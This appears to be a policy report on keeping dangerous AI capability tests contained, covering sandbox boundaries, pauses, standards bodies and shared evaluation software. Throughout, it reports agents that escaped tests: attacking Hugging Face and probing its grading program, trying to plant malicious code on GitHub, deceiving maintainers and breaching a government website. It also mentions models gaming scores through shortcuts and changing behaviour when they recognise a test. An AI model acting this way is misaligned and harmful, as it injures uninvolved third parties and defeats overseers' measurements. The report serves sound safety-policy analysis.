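Testers sometimes have to switch off safeguards that would hide what they want to measure. To keep this safe, Lu separates two boundaries. The agent and its practice targets sit in an inner sandbox, where testers may switch off selected protections. An outer boundary surrounds the sandbox, and its controls stay on throughout and prevent any effect on the real world.

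A company running a finished product has no such inner area. Lu explains that the company keeps its controls active throughout the system because any unsafe action could reach a customer or a stranger. It also has to monitor huge numbers of ordinary users without interrupting them at every false alarm. Testers have fewer runs to watch, so they can record more, flag smaller anomalies and review the riskiest runs closely. But they must stop a run if it threatens the outer boundary or reaches limits agreed in advance.

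AISI broke this principle in its July tests by relaxing both the classifiers inside the sandbox and the limits on internet access around it. Relaxing only one might have been tolerable. With the classifiers on, a model would probably have refused some of the harmful actions, and without internet access it could not have carried them out against anyone.

In a later AISI test, the arrangement worked despite a mistake. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong defences and no weakness that AISI planted. AISI disabled the safeguards of the OpenAI models it tested. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error gave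 the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, and its statement that the internet was off in every run. The error made the result harder to interpret, but the agents could not have attacked a real company without internet access.

An outer boundary may not hold against an agent that is better at computer security than the people who built the boundary. Lu's partial answer is that a control can block a forbidden connection without understanding the agent's plan, and that checking one specific condition can be much easier than solving the agent's task. Lu accepts that this is not true of every safety property. The argument also assumes that the control has no unknown weakness, and that assumption failed in OpenAI's isolated environment. Lu's strongest argument for the outer boundary is that stopping an agent after it has acted may not undo what it has done to somebody else's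 system.

### Whether a safer test measures less

AISI had a reason for leaving the internet open. AISI says it wanted to give agents the tools that an attacker would have. Behind this choice is a general argument that safer tests are less informative:

1. A test of dangerous capability should show what a model could do for a real attacker.
2. Real attackers have internet access, which lets them download tools and look up information.
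3. A model tested without internet access lacks this help, so the test understates its capability.
4. Developers and governments use the results to decide how much protection a model needs.
5. Containment therefore hides risk and can leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

It's hard to dispute that attackers have the internet or that decisions depend on test results. The claim that a closed test understates capability is weaker. It is surely true sometimes, but the size of the effect depends on the task and the model. An agent that needs one obscure tool may fail without it, whereas another may write the tool itself.

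The effect also matters much more when a model fails than when it succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves a system has at least the capability the task required, so a result sets a lower bound on capability. If a model takes over a well-defended network without internet access, testers don't need to connect it to the internet to learn that it is dangerous. If it fails, they don't know whether the cause was a lack of skill or of tools.

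GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Working offline evidently did not hide the Astra models' capability. It is unclear from this test whether internet access would have helped Sol, and the argument against containment is strongest in cases like this. A developer would need more evidence than a model's failure on an offline test to call the model safe.

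Containment hides risk only if somebody also mistakes the lower bound for an upper one. AISI tried to prevent this with Zero Energy by calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. The label doesn't remove the problem entirely, because if a company's policy requires stronger protection above some capability level, somebody still has to decide how far below that level an offline score must fall before the company can ignore the difference.

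Internet access is only one difference between a test and an attack, and some others make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several for Zero Energy. The network had automated protection but no security team responding to the attack. It was small and had no real employees and no cloud services, which most organisations now use. The configuration error also gave the models a head start. A senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. So the score is a lower bound on what the models could do in that setting, but not on their success against real companies.

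An open internet connection can also distort the measurement. The agent may use it to look for a shortcut that no attacker could use, such as the test answers or, as apparently happened in the Hugging Face attack, details of how the grading program works. A high score obtained this way would be weak evidence of the model's skill at finding flaws in software.

Containment causes a different problem for tests of what a model *tends* to do. These depend on whether the model responds as it would in a real situation, and Lu notes that a capable agent may recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. For example, this limited what Anthropic could conclude from its simulated exercise. Internet access would make the setting more convincing, but it would also let the model harm real people if it behaved badly, so testers have good reason to improve the simulation first.

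#### Simulated services

Testers can stock the closed environment with tools the agent would look for online, reproduce websites and invent people for it to deal with. Zero Energy is good evidence that a simulation can reveal advanced capabilities. The models started with a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security-testing tools, and Help Net Security reports that they built or repaired other tools as needed. AISI had not seen this kind of original research in its earlier ranges.

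AISI ran Zero Energy only with the internet off, so it does not show that a simulation gives the same score as an open test. Measuring the difference would require running the same models on the same range under both conditions.

Simulations are also slow to build. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Testers who rely on simulation therefore have to keep building new ranges, because models quickly solve the old ones. Connecting a simpler range to the internet is far cheaper, which helps explain why the practice became common.

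#### Staged access

Testers can also start with the internet off and allow more access only if the result leaves an important question open. Given the Zero Energy results, they could have stopped after the first stage for both Astra models, because that stage gave a lower bound on capability and more access could only have confirmed that the models were capable. They might have considered a second stage for GPT-5.6 Sol.

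This would reserve the riskier conditions for models that had already failed a closed test, which are likely to be the less capable ones. But it would not make the second stage safe, because a model that is poor at the intended task can still deceive a stranger. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests.

AISI plans a related comparison. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have two starting positions, one outside the simulated network and one inside it. This should separate a model's ability to get in from what it can do once it is there. Testers could use the same method to compare different levels of internet access and estimate from the results how much containment weakens the measurement.

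#### Approved exceptions

The American agencies' allowlist is a form of approved exception. The network stays closed except for destinations the task requires, and the operator monitors the traffic. AISI now also requires a justification for open access in each test.

AISI's own incident suggests that exceptions could preserve much of the benefit of open access. Its connection was open for downloading tools, which doesn't require the ability to message strangers or invent identities. But approving a whole website can allow more than downloads. AISI's agents tried to get malicious code accepted on GitHub, which is also an ordinary place to download software, so an exception for GitHub would have needed to permit downloads and block everything else.

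An exception also depends on the restrictions around it, and an agent may get past them, as in OpenAI's chatbot case in September. To learn how an allowlist affects the measurement, testers would need to compare scores under it with scores under open access, ideally inside a simulated internet where neither condition could harm anyone.

### Stopping and restarting

Pausing a test prevents further harm while the testers don't yet know what went wrong. It also disrupts the measurement more than any other safeguard, because a paused test produces no results. Testers therefore need to decide in advance what would justify a restart. Otherwise, they may restart because they are under pressure to produce results.

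After ending its runs in July, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it could complete the three changes. Several teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and by 1 October AISI said it could resume most of its evaluation activity. It called this the end of a first phase and said work remained.

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a broader pause, lasting several weeks, that also included the company's higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. This went further than AISI's pause by covering hazardous training as well as hazardous testing.

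OpenAI paused work more than once. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company had stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, so that work that met them could continue. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment, and a longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run, which the company lifted on 28 August. After the chatbot episode on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

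AISI waited for three named changes, OpenAI waited at first until work met its own controls and later until it was confident, and Anthropic resumed after a pause it chose itself. None of the three could have adopted the American conditions for restarting, because the agencies published them only in October. AISI's condition was the easiest for outsiders to understand, because AISI named the changes before making them. But "tighter controls" can mean a small adjustment or a complete redesign, and AISI itself decided when they were tight enough.

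Practice 7 would have given all three a common list of checks. Replaying the incident is probably the most useful check, because it can show that a repair doesn't work, as it did for one set of Anthropic's monitors. A developer that learned this before restarting could improve those monitors or avoid relying on them.

The practice would not have given them a common threshold, though. The agencies say work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, but they let those leaders decide what level is satisfactory. Two laboratories could therefore follow every step, find the same remaining risk and reach opposite decisions. The agencies also recommend recording the risk that leaders accepted, which would at least let someone compare those decisions afterwards.

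### How far the guidance reaches biology and chemistry

ASD wrote its guidance for cyber testing, and AISI made its three changes in response to a cyber incident. The American practices are somewhat broader because they concern agents in general, including those that move machinery or spend money. They would therefore apply fairly well to an agent that operated laboratory robots or ordered chemicals during a test. The operator could limit which machines the agent controlled and which suppliers it contacted, and could require a person to approve each purchase.

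Safeguards such as network allowlists and revocable credentials are much less suited to a test like the one Hong and colleagues ran, in which novices did laboratory work with a chatbot's advice. That test had no agent to confine. If such a trial went wrong, the harm would come from a person and a biological material, which these safeguards would not contain. It would also be harder to reverse. Operators can rebuild a compromised computer from a clean copy, but they can't retrieve an organism that has left the building or make participants forget a technique.

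Lu's two boundaries still describe the trial well. The inner one was relaxed, because the chatbots were unfiltered, while the laboratory's biosafety rules and the harmless materials formed the outer one. These safeguards limited the measurement much as a closed cyber range does. Success with a harmless substitute may not predict success with the dangerous original, and a failure leaves some doubt about what the person could have done with different materials. Cyber testers can open the internet for one more run, but biology has no equivalent, because a more realistic test could require making the very thing the testers want to prevent.

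Biological and chemical tests can use several of the organisational practices from cyber tests with little change, including a risk assessment, authorisation by a senior person, agreed reasons to stop and a check before resuming. Keeping evidence needs more care, since a full transcript of a successful biological or chemical evaluation might contain dangerous instructions. The testers would have to restrict who could read it, and they might need to destroy a hazardous sample that an investigator would have liked to examine.

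MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-response framework and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. That part could cover cases where an AI system causes harm even though its computer security worked, which is the more likely kind of failure when a model advises a person at a laboratory bench.

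## Who brings the parties together

Nobody has the authority to tell every developer, institute and contractor, across several countries, how to run a dangerous test. Shared safeguards therefore depend on bringing independent organisations together to compare practices and perhaps draft common norms. Several bodies now do this for AI testing, and they differ a good deal in whom they invite.

### What a convener can and cannot do

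King Charles gathered the leaders of frontier AI companies at Dumfries House in September 2026. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he urged them to establish controls. He did little more than bring them together. Chief executives were likely to accept his invitation, but he could not require anything of them.

President Trump, who had far more power over the same companies, also chose to convene them. Late that month he hosted technology executives at the White House for lunch and the signing of a voluntary safety agreement. The agreement is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and the administration had not yet explained how it would work. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the agreement was "no substitute for hard law".

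Standard-setting goes further than convening because it produces a text precise enough to check a laboratory's work against. A standard can still be voluntary, while regulation adds a legal duty and a penalty. Australia's government chose regulation in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a planned law that would require frontier companies to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents, with a new regulator to enforce it. The government left the thresholds and the starting date for later consultation. Even a regulator has to convene the parties before it can write workable rules, because most of the people who know how these tests run work for the organisations it wants to regulate.

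One body can play more than one of these roles. NIST convenes the parties and writes standards, but it does not regulate AI developers, so they can legally ignore its guidance.

### Forums for developers and for evaluators

Only developers can join the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its staff began publishing in October 2023 with a piece on what red-teaming is, and its later publications cover biological safety tests, outside assessments and the management of advanced cyber risks. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, issued in July 2024, acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety was still relatively immature. The Forum also shares information about risks among its members and speaks to lawmakers. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), testified to a House subcommittee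 on cybersecurity in June.

With a closed membership, engineers from rival companies can discuss weaknesses in their test environments more freely, because no journalist, regulator or customer is listening. But every member would have to pay for a stricter safeguard, and none of them speaks for the people a failed test might harm.

Independent evaluators have their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum, chaired by Conrad Stosz of the non-profit research organisation Transluce. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to embed outside evaluators, which means giving them standing access inside the company. The signatories want those evaluators to keep full editorial control, to disclose conflicts of interest and to refuse any payment that depends on what they find. They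 also want each company to embed several organisations and to let them say publicly where they disagree.

Most of these conditions protect the evaluator's independence, and they barely cover how to contain a test. But the letter does call for companies to let evaluators examine serious incidents and the companies' safeguards, which would include those around testing. The group also gives evaluators some bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An evaluator that is alone in insisting on editorial control may lose the work to one that doesn't, but a company can't avoid the demand this way if all evaluators make it.

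### Government conveners

AISI announced its own plan on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The plan helps carry out the Prime Minister's commitment, made at the United Nations in September, to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

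AISI says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It has no power to do so, but the stance is also prudent, because companies would probably share fewer unreleased models with the institute if it meant to turn its findings into rules.

AISI has an unusual qualification for the job because it recently had an incident of its own. It can tell developers in detail how its judgement about open internet access became outdated, which is more persuasive than advice from an organisation that has never run such a test. But AISI is not a neutral chair, because it would have to follow whatever practice it helps to write, and a demanding rule on internet access would slow its own work.

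The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain coordinates it in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agreed, after meeting in San Diego in 2025, that an evaluator should set the purpose of a test before running it, report the methods openly enough for others to repeat the work, state the uncertainty and check the transcripts for faults.

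The listed points all concern whether a result can be trusted, and none covers keeping the agent off third parties' computers. The agreement to check transcripts comes closest, since a tester who reads them to verify a score may also notice that the agent has acted outside the exercise.

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, with companies and civil society groups present. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed its first best-practice document at the time of the meeting. The document advises third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. Members said they would work on further practices next, particularly for agents.

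Some of the members' separate papers deal more directly with safe testing. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic test environments for whole AI systems, which is where realism and containment conflict. To save time and money, France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources work out which decision a test will inform, then begin with lightweight tests and go deeper only if the results give a reason to. This approach would also reduce the number of hazardous runs, because testers would have no reason to start one if they knew that no result would change the decision.

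NIST drew on a wider group, with over 400 participants at its workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the October guidance to that workshop. NIST also runs the consortium whose Task Group 8, on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, commented on the guidance. Of all the government efforts, this one has gone furthest in turning a meeting into a text about containment, which took five months.

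A convener also depends on what the participants know. NIST held its workshop in May, but Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so nobody at the workshop could have learned from the incident.

### The proposed standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by the American securities industry, that polices brokers under federal oversight. An AI equivalent would set benchmarks, and any organisation whose model passed them would count as a "Frontier Lab". These laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in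 the United States.

Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. He told Axios that the other main laboratory leaders agreed in broad terms, and that he hoped the body could start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The proposal is mainly about whether a finished model is safe to release, though Hassabis also says developers should be encouraged to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet key staff. But the body would itself test models for cyber and biological dangers, with help from government laboratories, and would eventually write its own secret tests. As another organisation running high-risk evaluations, and on every frontier model, it would need safeguards at least as good as those it recommended to others.

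OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

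李 gives the fullest summary of that report in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to 李, the White House had considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled when the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the laboratories' earlier promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit them. The working group had not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself, how it would divide the work with the American institute or who could join.

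OpenAI's statement confirms that the three companies are working on such a body. Details of its name, functions and timetable come from unnamed sources, who said the companies were still discussing in late September who should lead it. Reports in early October that the companies had formed the body are therefore unconfirmed.

If SAFA opens on these terms, it will lack the backing of federal law and a federal regulator, which is what allows FINRA to discipline brokers. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight. Without it, SAFA could write standards for companies that chose to accept them but could do little about those that declined. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but 李 reports that it would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments, as would many open-source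 developers.

Some people in the industry also doubt that another body would help. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding an organisation. The suspicion is reasonable, because the same companies already have a forum with much the same aims. SAFA would be worth having if it did what the Forum does not. Approving auditors is the most promising of its reported functions, because an auditor who risked losing that approval would have a reason to be thorough.

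### Asking experts separately

All these bodies rely on meetings or discussion of drafts, where the best-resourced organisations tend to have the most influence. The Delphi method tries to avoid this. Organisers put questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately and usually anonymously. The organisers then show the panel a summary of the answers and ask again, so that experts can change their minds without publicly giving way to anyone. The result shows where the experts agree and where they remain divided.

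Researchers are using the Delphi method to look for consensus on evaluation standards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) systematically reviews evaluation practices, with two reviewers at each step, and uses the findings as the starting material for a Delphi study. *Evaluation Cards* warns that its review draws on highly cited work and may under-represent emerging or marginal views. This limitation matters particularly for safe testing, because papers take years to gather citations and the field only began to rethink how it contains agents in the summer of 2026. A panel that starts from well-known practices could agree firmly on how to report a benchmark score but hardly consider whether the test machine should be connected to the internet.

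A Delphi study can't commit anybody either. An employee may privately tell the organisers that a safeguard is necessary, but their company may still not pay for it. The organisers can at least learn from an anonymous answer that the obstacle is the company's budget rather than a technical disagreement.

### Whether competition law stands in the way

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in a September essay and asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According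 to Fladgate, he warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep newcomers out.

Whether the laboratories need a waiver depends on what they want to agree on. American law does not forbid competitors to set standards together. Courts generally weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and they are much harsher towards agreements to fix prices or limit output. A common rule that test machines stay offline unless someone has justified a connection would be a small burden on each laboratory and would not stop any of them from selling anything. The Frontier Model Forum has published shared advice for three years without the waiver that Amodei is asking for.

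Hassabis's proposal also included coordinating a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Companies that jointly delay better products are limiting output, whatever their motive, so a slowdown agreement has the strongest case for a waiver and for having a public authority decide when the slowdown begins and ends.

Some agreements about testing fall between these cases. After the incidents involving a single contractor, several laboratories might wish to agree not to hire contractors without certain safeguards. That would be a sensible precaution, but a contractor that suddenly lost its customers could call it a boycott. A standard could also demand monitoring that only the richest laboratories can afford, a concern close to Ferguson's. 李 mentions similar fears about SAFA, particularly for open-source developers.

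A waiver seems unnecessary for containment and monitoring, though a cautious company lawyer may still advise engineers to say nothing to a rival. The competition authorities could deal with that more easily than Congress, since both authorities have procedures for telling companies in advance how they view a proposed arrangement. A laboratory would learn whether a specific rule was acceptable, and the authorities would keep their power to challenge later rules.

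### Secrecy

Participants also have to be free to say what went wrong. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in early October 2026 said that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

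Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and both sides may be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy by talking to an evaluator. The effect on convening is the same either way. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. An engineer who is unsure whether talking to METR could get them fired will be just as careful at a workshop, and the convener will then hear only what the company's communications staff have approved.

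Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how an agent escaped a test environment could help someone repeat the escape, and a laboratory's test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. The International Network's members left open what evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold hazardous data sets and the details of successful attacks.

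An organisation can explain that it left the internet open during a test, who approved this and how long the agents ran before anyone noticed, without revealing its technical methods. These are the facts that other testers most need. A convener could make them easier to share by agreeing with each company beforehand which facts its staff may discuss, so that the staff don't have to guess.

Elon Musk has suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, which would raise both problems. A laboratory would have to give its unreleased model to a rival, which would learn the model's strengths, and the two would then discuss whether it should go on sale.

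### The interruption of British access

A convener can also lose the model access that makes its advice useful. In September 2026, AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, and it said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

Accounts differ on how far the White House then went to keep new models from British testers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had "blocked" access for testing bodies outside the United States. The Indian Express describes a request, and notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express's weaker claim is safer to rely on. Even a request can be enough to keep models from AISI, because its agreements with developers are voluntary and an American company has more to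 fear from its own government than from a British institute.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the newest models again. He named only Gemini 4 Argon and did not make clear whether the institute had also received Mythos 5.1. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the tests followed work with the developers and the American government. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident about the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

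AISI published its plan for best practice on the same day. To help write the rules for testing the newest models, AISI needs to have tested them, and it can do so only while the American government doesn't object. The interruption is also awkward for the International Network. Britain coordinates the Network and the United States is a member, but membership evidently did not guarantee that one country's institute could examine models built by another country's companies. Members can still agree on methods, because the method for keeping a test offline is the same for old and new models. But they will find it harder to notice when a new model has made the method inadequate, as AISI failed to do in July.

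### Who is missing

Testing contractors have no defined place in the Frontier Model Forum, the International Network or the reported plans for SAFA, though they would be among the most useful participants. Irregular built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a contractor that works for several laboratories sees how each one specifies a test and where their instructions conflict. Laboratories can write a common rule into their contracts with contractors, but a rule drafted without the people who connect the machines may miss where the connection goes wrong. NIST's open workshop is the easiest of these settings for a contractor to join.

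Chinese developers are also absent. China does not belong to the International Network, and the American laboratories' forums have no Chinese members. Governments have reasons for this, since explaining how to measure a model's skill at attacking networks reveals something about attack and defence to a rival state. The case for excluding Chinese laboratories from talks on containment is weaker, because advice to rehearse an emergency shutdown or keep a test machine offline gives no military advantage, and an agent that escapes from a Chinese test can reach the same internet as one that escapes from an American test. Under Hassabis's proposal, Chinese companies would have to pass an American body's tests to sell frontier models in the United States, even if they had no part in writing those tests.

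The widest recent attempt to bring the parties together also leaves out major governments and developers. In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands joined ten AI companies in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada signed. The American and Chinese governments did not, nor did Google or Meta. Google is helping to plan SAFA and Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so most of the big Western developers take part in at least one of these groups, but no single group includes them all.

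People harmed by a failed test have the weakest position. They can't join beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. After the July incidents, a convener could have invited Hugging Face, the companies that Claude broke into or the open-source maintainers whom AISI's agents tried to deceive. They know things the testers don't, such as what an agent's activity looks like to its target and whom they tried to call when they noticed it. Australia's government was in the same position after the intrusion into its health website. When it considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, it could order a review and announce a law, whereas a volunteer who maintains free software can reject the malicious code and complain in public.

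## The forms a shared practice takes

Once testers agree on a safeguard, they have to write it down. A rule in one company's rulebook applies to different people than the same rule in a contract, and it is much easier to change. The table lists the main forms from least to most binding.

| Form | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | How exact it is | How fast it can change | What follows from a breach |
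|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy that others copy | One developer | Its own staff, and anyone who copies it | As exact as the company likes | Within days | Embarrassment, if outsiders find out |
| Industry issue brief | A trade body, with its members' experts | Mostly developers | Loose | Months | Nothing |
| Shared software | An institute or company, with outside contributors | Anyone who installs it | Fully exact about what it controls | Days, once users update | The program may block the action, unless the user changes the setting |
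| Institute's guidance | One or more government institutes | Evaluators or developers in general | Exact in places | Months to a year | Nothing formal, though readers may trust the results less |
| Bilateral testing agreement | A developer and an institute | Those two | As exact as both want | As soon as both agree | Either side can end the cooperation |
| Contract clause | A developer and its contractor | Those two | Exact enough to argue over in court | By amendment or at renewal | Lost business, perhaps damages |
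| Formal technical standard | A standards committee | Any organisation that adopts it | Defined terms and checkable requirements | Years | Loss of a certificate, if the standard has one |

The order is only rough. Shared software is among the looser forms because nobody has to install it and users can often change its settings, but a program specifies the things it controls more exactly than any standard does.

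### Company policies and industry briefs

Developers have copied one another's policies before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the spread of documents in which companies state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and a company tried it out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve policies were public.

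More companies have adopted the general headings of safety policies than the harder commitments. All twelve companies describe protections for released models, but only eight say when they would halt development, and only seven say they intend to draw out a model's full ability in tests. METR lists nine elements common to the policies, and containing the tests is not among them. A company that copies a policy can leave out the expensive parts and can rewrite its own version at any time.

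OpenAI wrote *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) for others to use. The company asks evaluators to state whether a test supports a claim about what the model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. It also asks them to describe the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, and to check for misleading scores. For example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted the successes that the model had obtained through shortcuts.

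Nearly all of OpenAI's playbook is about measuring well. OpenAI comes closest to discussing the safety of the test itself in a footnote, noting that harnesses built for longer work may change which unintended behaviours evaluators need to monitor. It also recommends giving the model whatever tools a capable user would reasonably use, which on its own favours connecting the model to the internet. OpenAI published the playbook on 29 May, about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review several matters the playbook had left out, including how it assesses a tester's request for internet access and when a test must stop.

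An issue brief collects practices that several companies already follow. The Frontier Model Forum based its first, in July 2024, on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts. The experts advised evaluators to vary their prompts, test whole systems as well as models on their own, and compare a model's help with what a web search would provide, but they gave no advice on containment.

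The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* is more detailed and describes three ways to judge how dangerous a model is. Testers can compare it with an older model that they already consider safe enough. They can check whether it removes a particular obstacle that experts think holds attackers back, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Or they can simulate much of an attack from start to finish, which gives the most direct evidence but is also the most hazardous. In the summary, the Forum asks designers of such simulations to balance realism with "appropriate safety safeguards" but names none. It calls the report a snapshot of current practice and accepts that other rigorous methods may be equally valid, so a developer could hardly violate it.

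By June 2026 the industry had written down much of what its testers would soon need, but in guidance for products in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends isolating agents, limiting which networks they can reach and restricting their access to what the task requires. It divides responsibility among developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services and users, and doesn't mention evaluators.

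One of the brief's proposals is that an agent in a higher-risk role should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This rule protects the user's data, but it would not have addressed the summer's problem. An agent on a practice network with an open internet connection and no private data would comply with the rule and could still attack an uninvolved third party.

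### Shared software and shared contractors

UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, as free software in May 2024. According to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, partly because Inspect had secure sandboxes that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect, other governments use the sandboxing tools, and more than 240 people have contributed code.

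None of these organisations had to sign anything or settle a disagreement with AISI first. Software can spread a practice faster than text because adopting it saves work. Someone following a document has to read it, decide what it means for their own systems and build what it describes. A program's developers have already done this, so a user who never thinks about isolation gets whatever isolation the default setting provides. When the developers improve the default, everyone who installs the next version gets the improvement.

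The Engineering Playbook, which AISI had released by July 2026, covers the infrastructure around Inspect in five layers called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. Isolate covers running tests safely, on the principle that containment should match the risk of the work. Connect also helps with safety, because it lets an organisation audit its researchers' calls to model providers. The other three are mainly about good measurement and enough computing power. AISI's playbook still devotes a larger share of its content to safety than the Forum's early briefs or OpenAI's playbook, probably because people who build a sandbox have to decide what it should block.

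Good software doesn't guarantee that people will use it safely, and AISI's July tests went wrong even though they ran on Inspect. A bad default would also spread as quickly as a good one, and users who adopted the software to avoid thinking about isolation would be the least likely to notice it.

A shared contractor can spread a fault in the same way. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks its fictional company names against real ones, but in one scenario it missed a little-known website. Several customers' models went through that scenario, so laboratories that had never discussed the test had the same accident. Irregular traces its customers' later disclosures to this one scenario, but the scenario can't account for all of the exposure, because Anthropic found machines online in three different scenarios.

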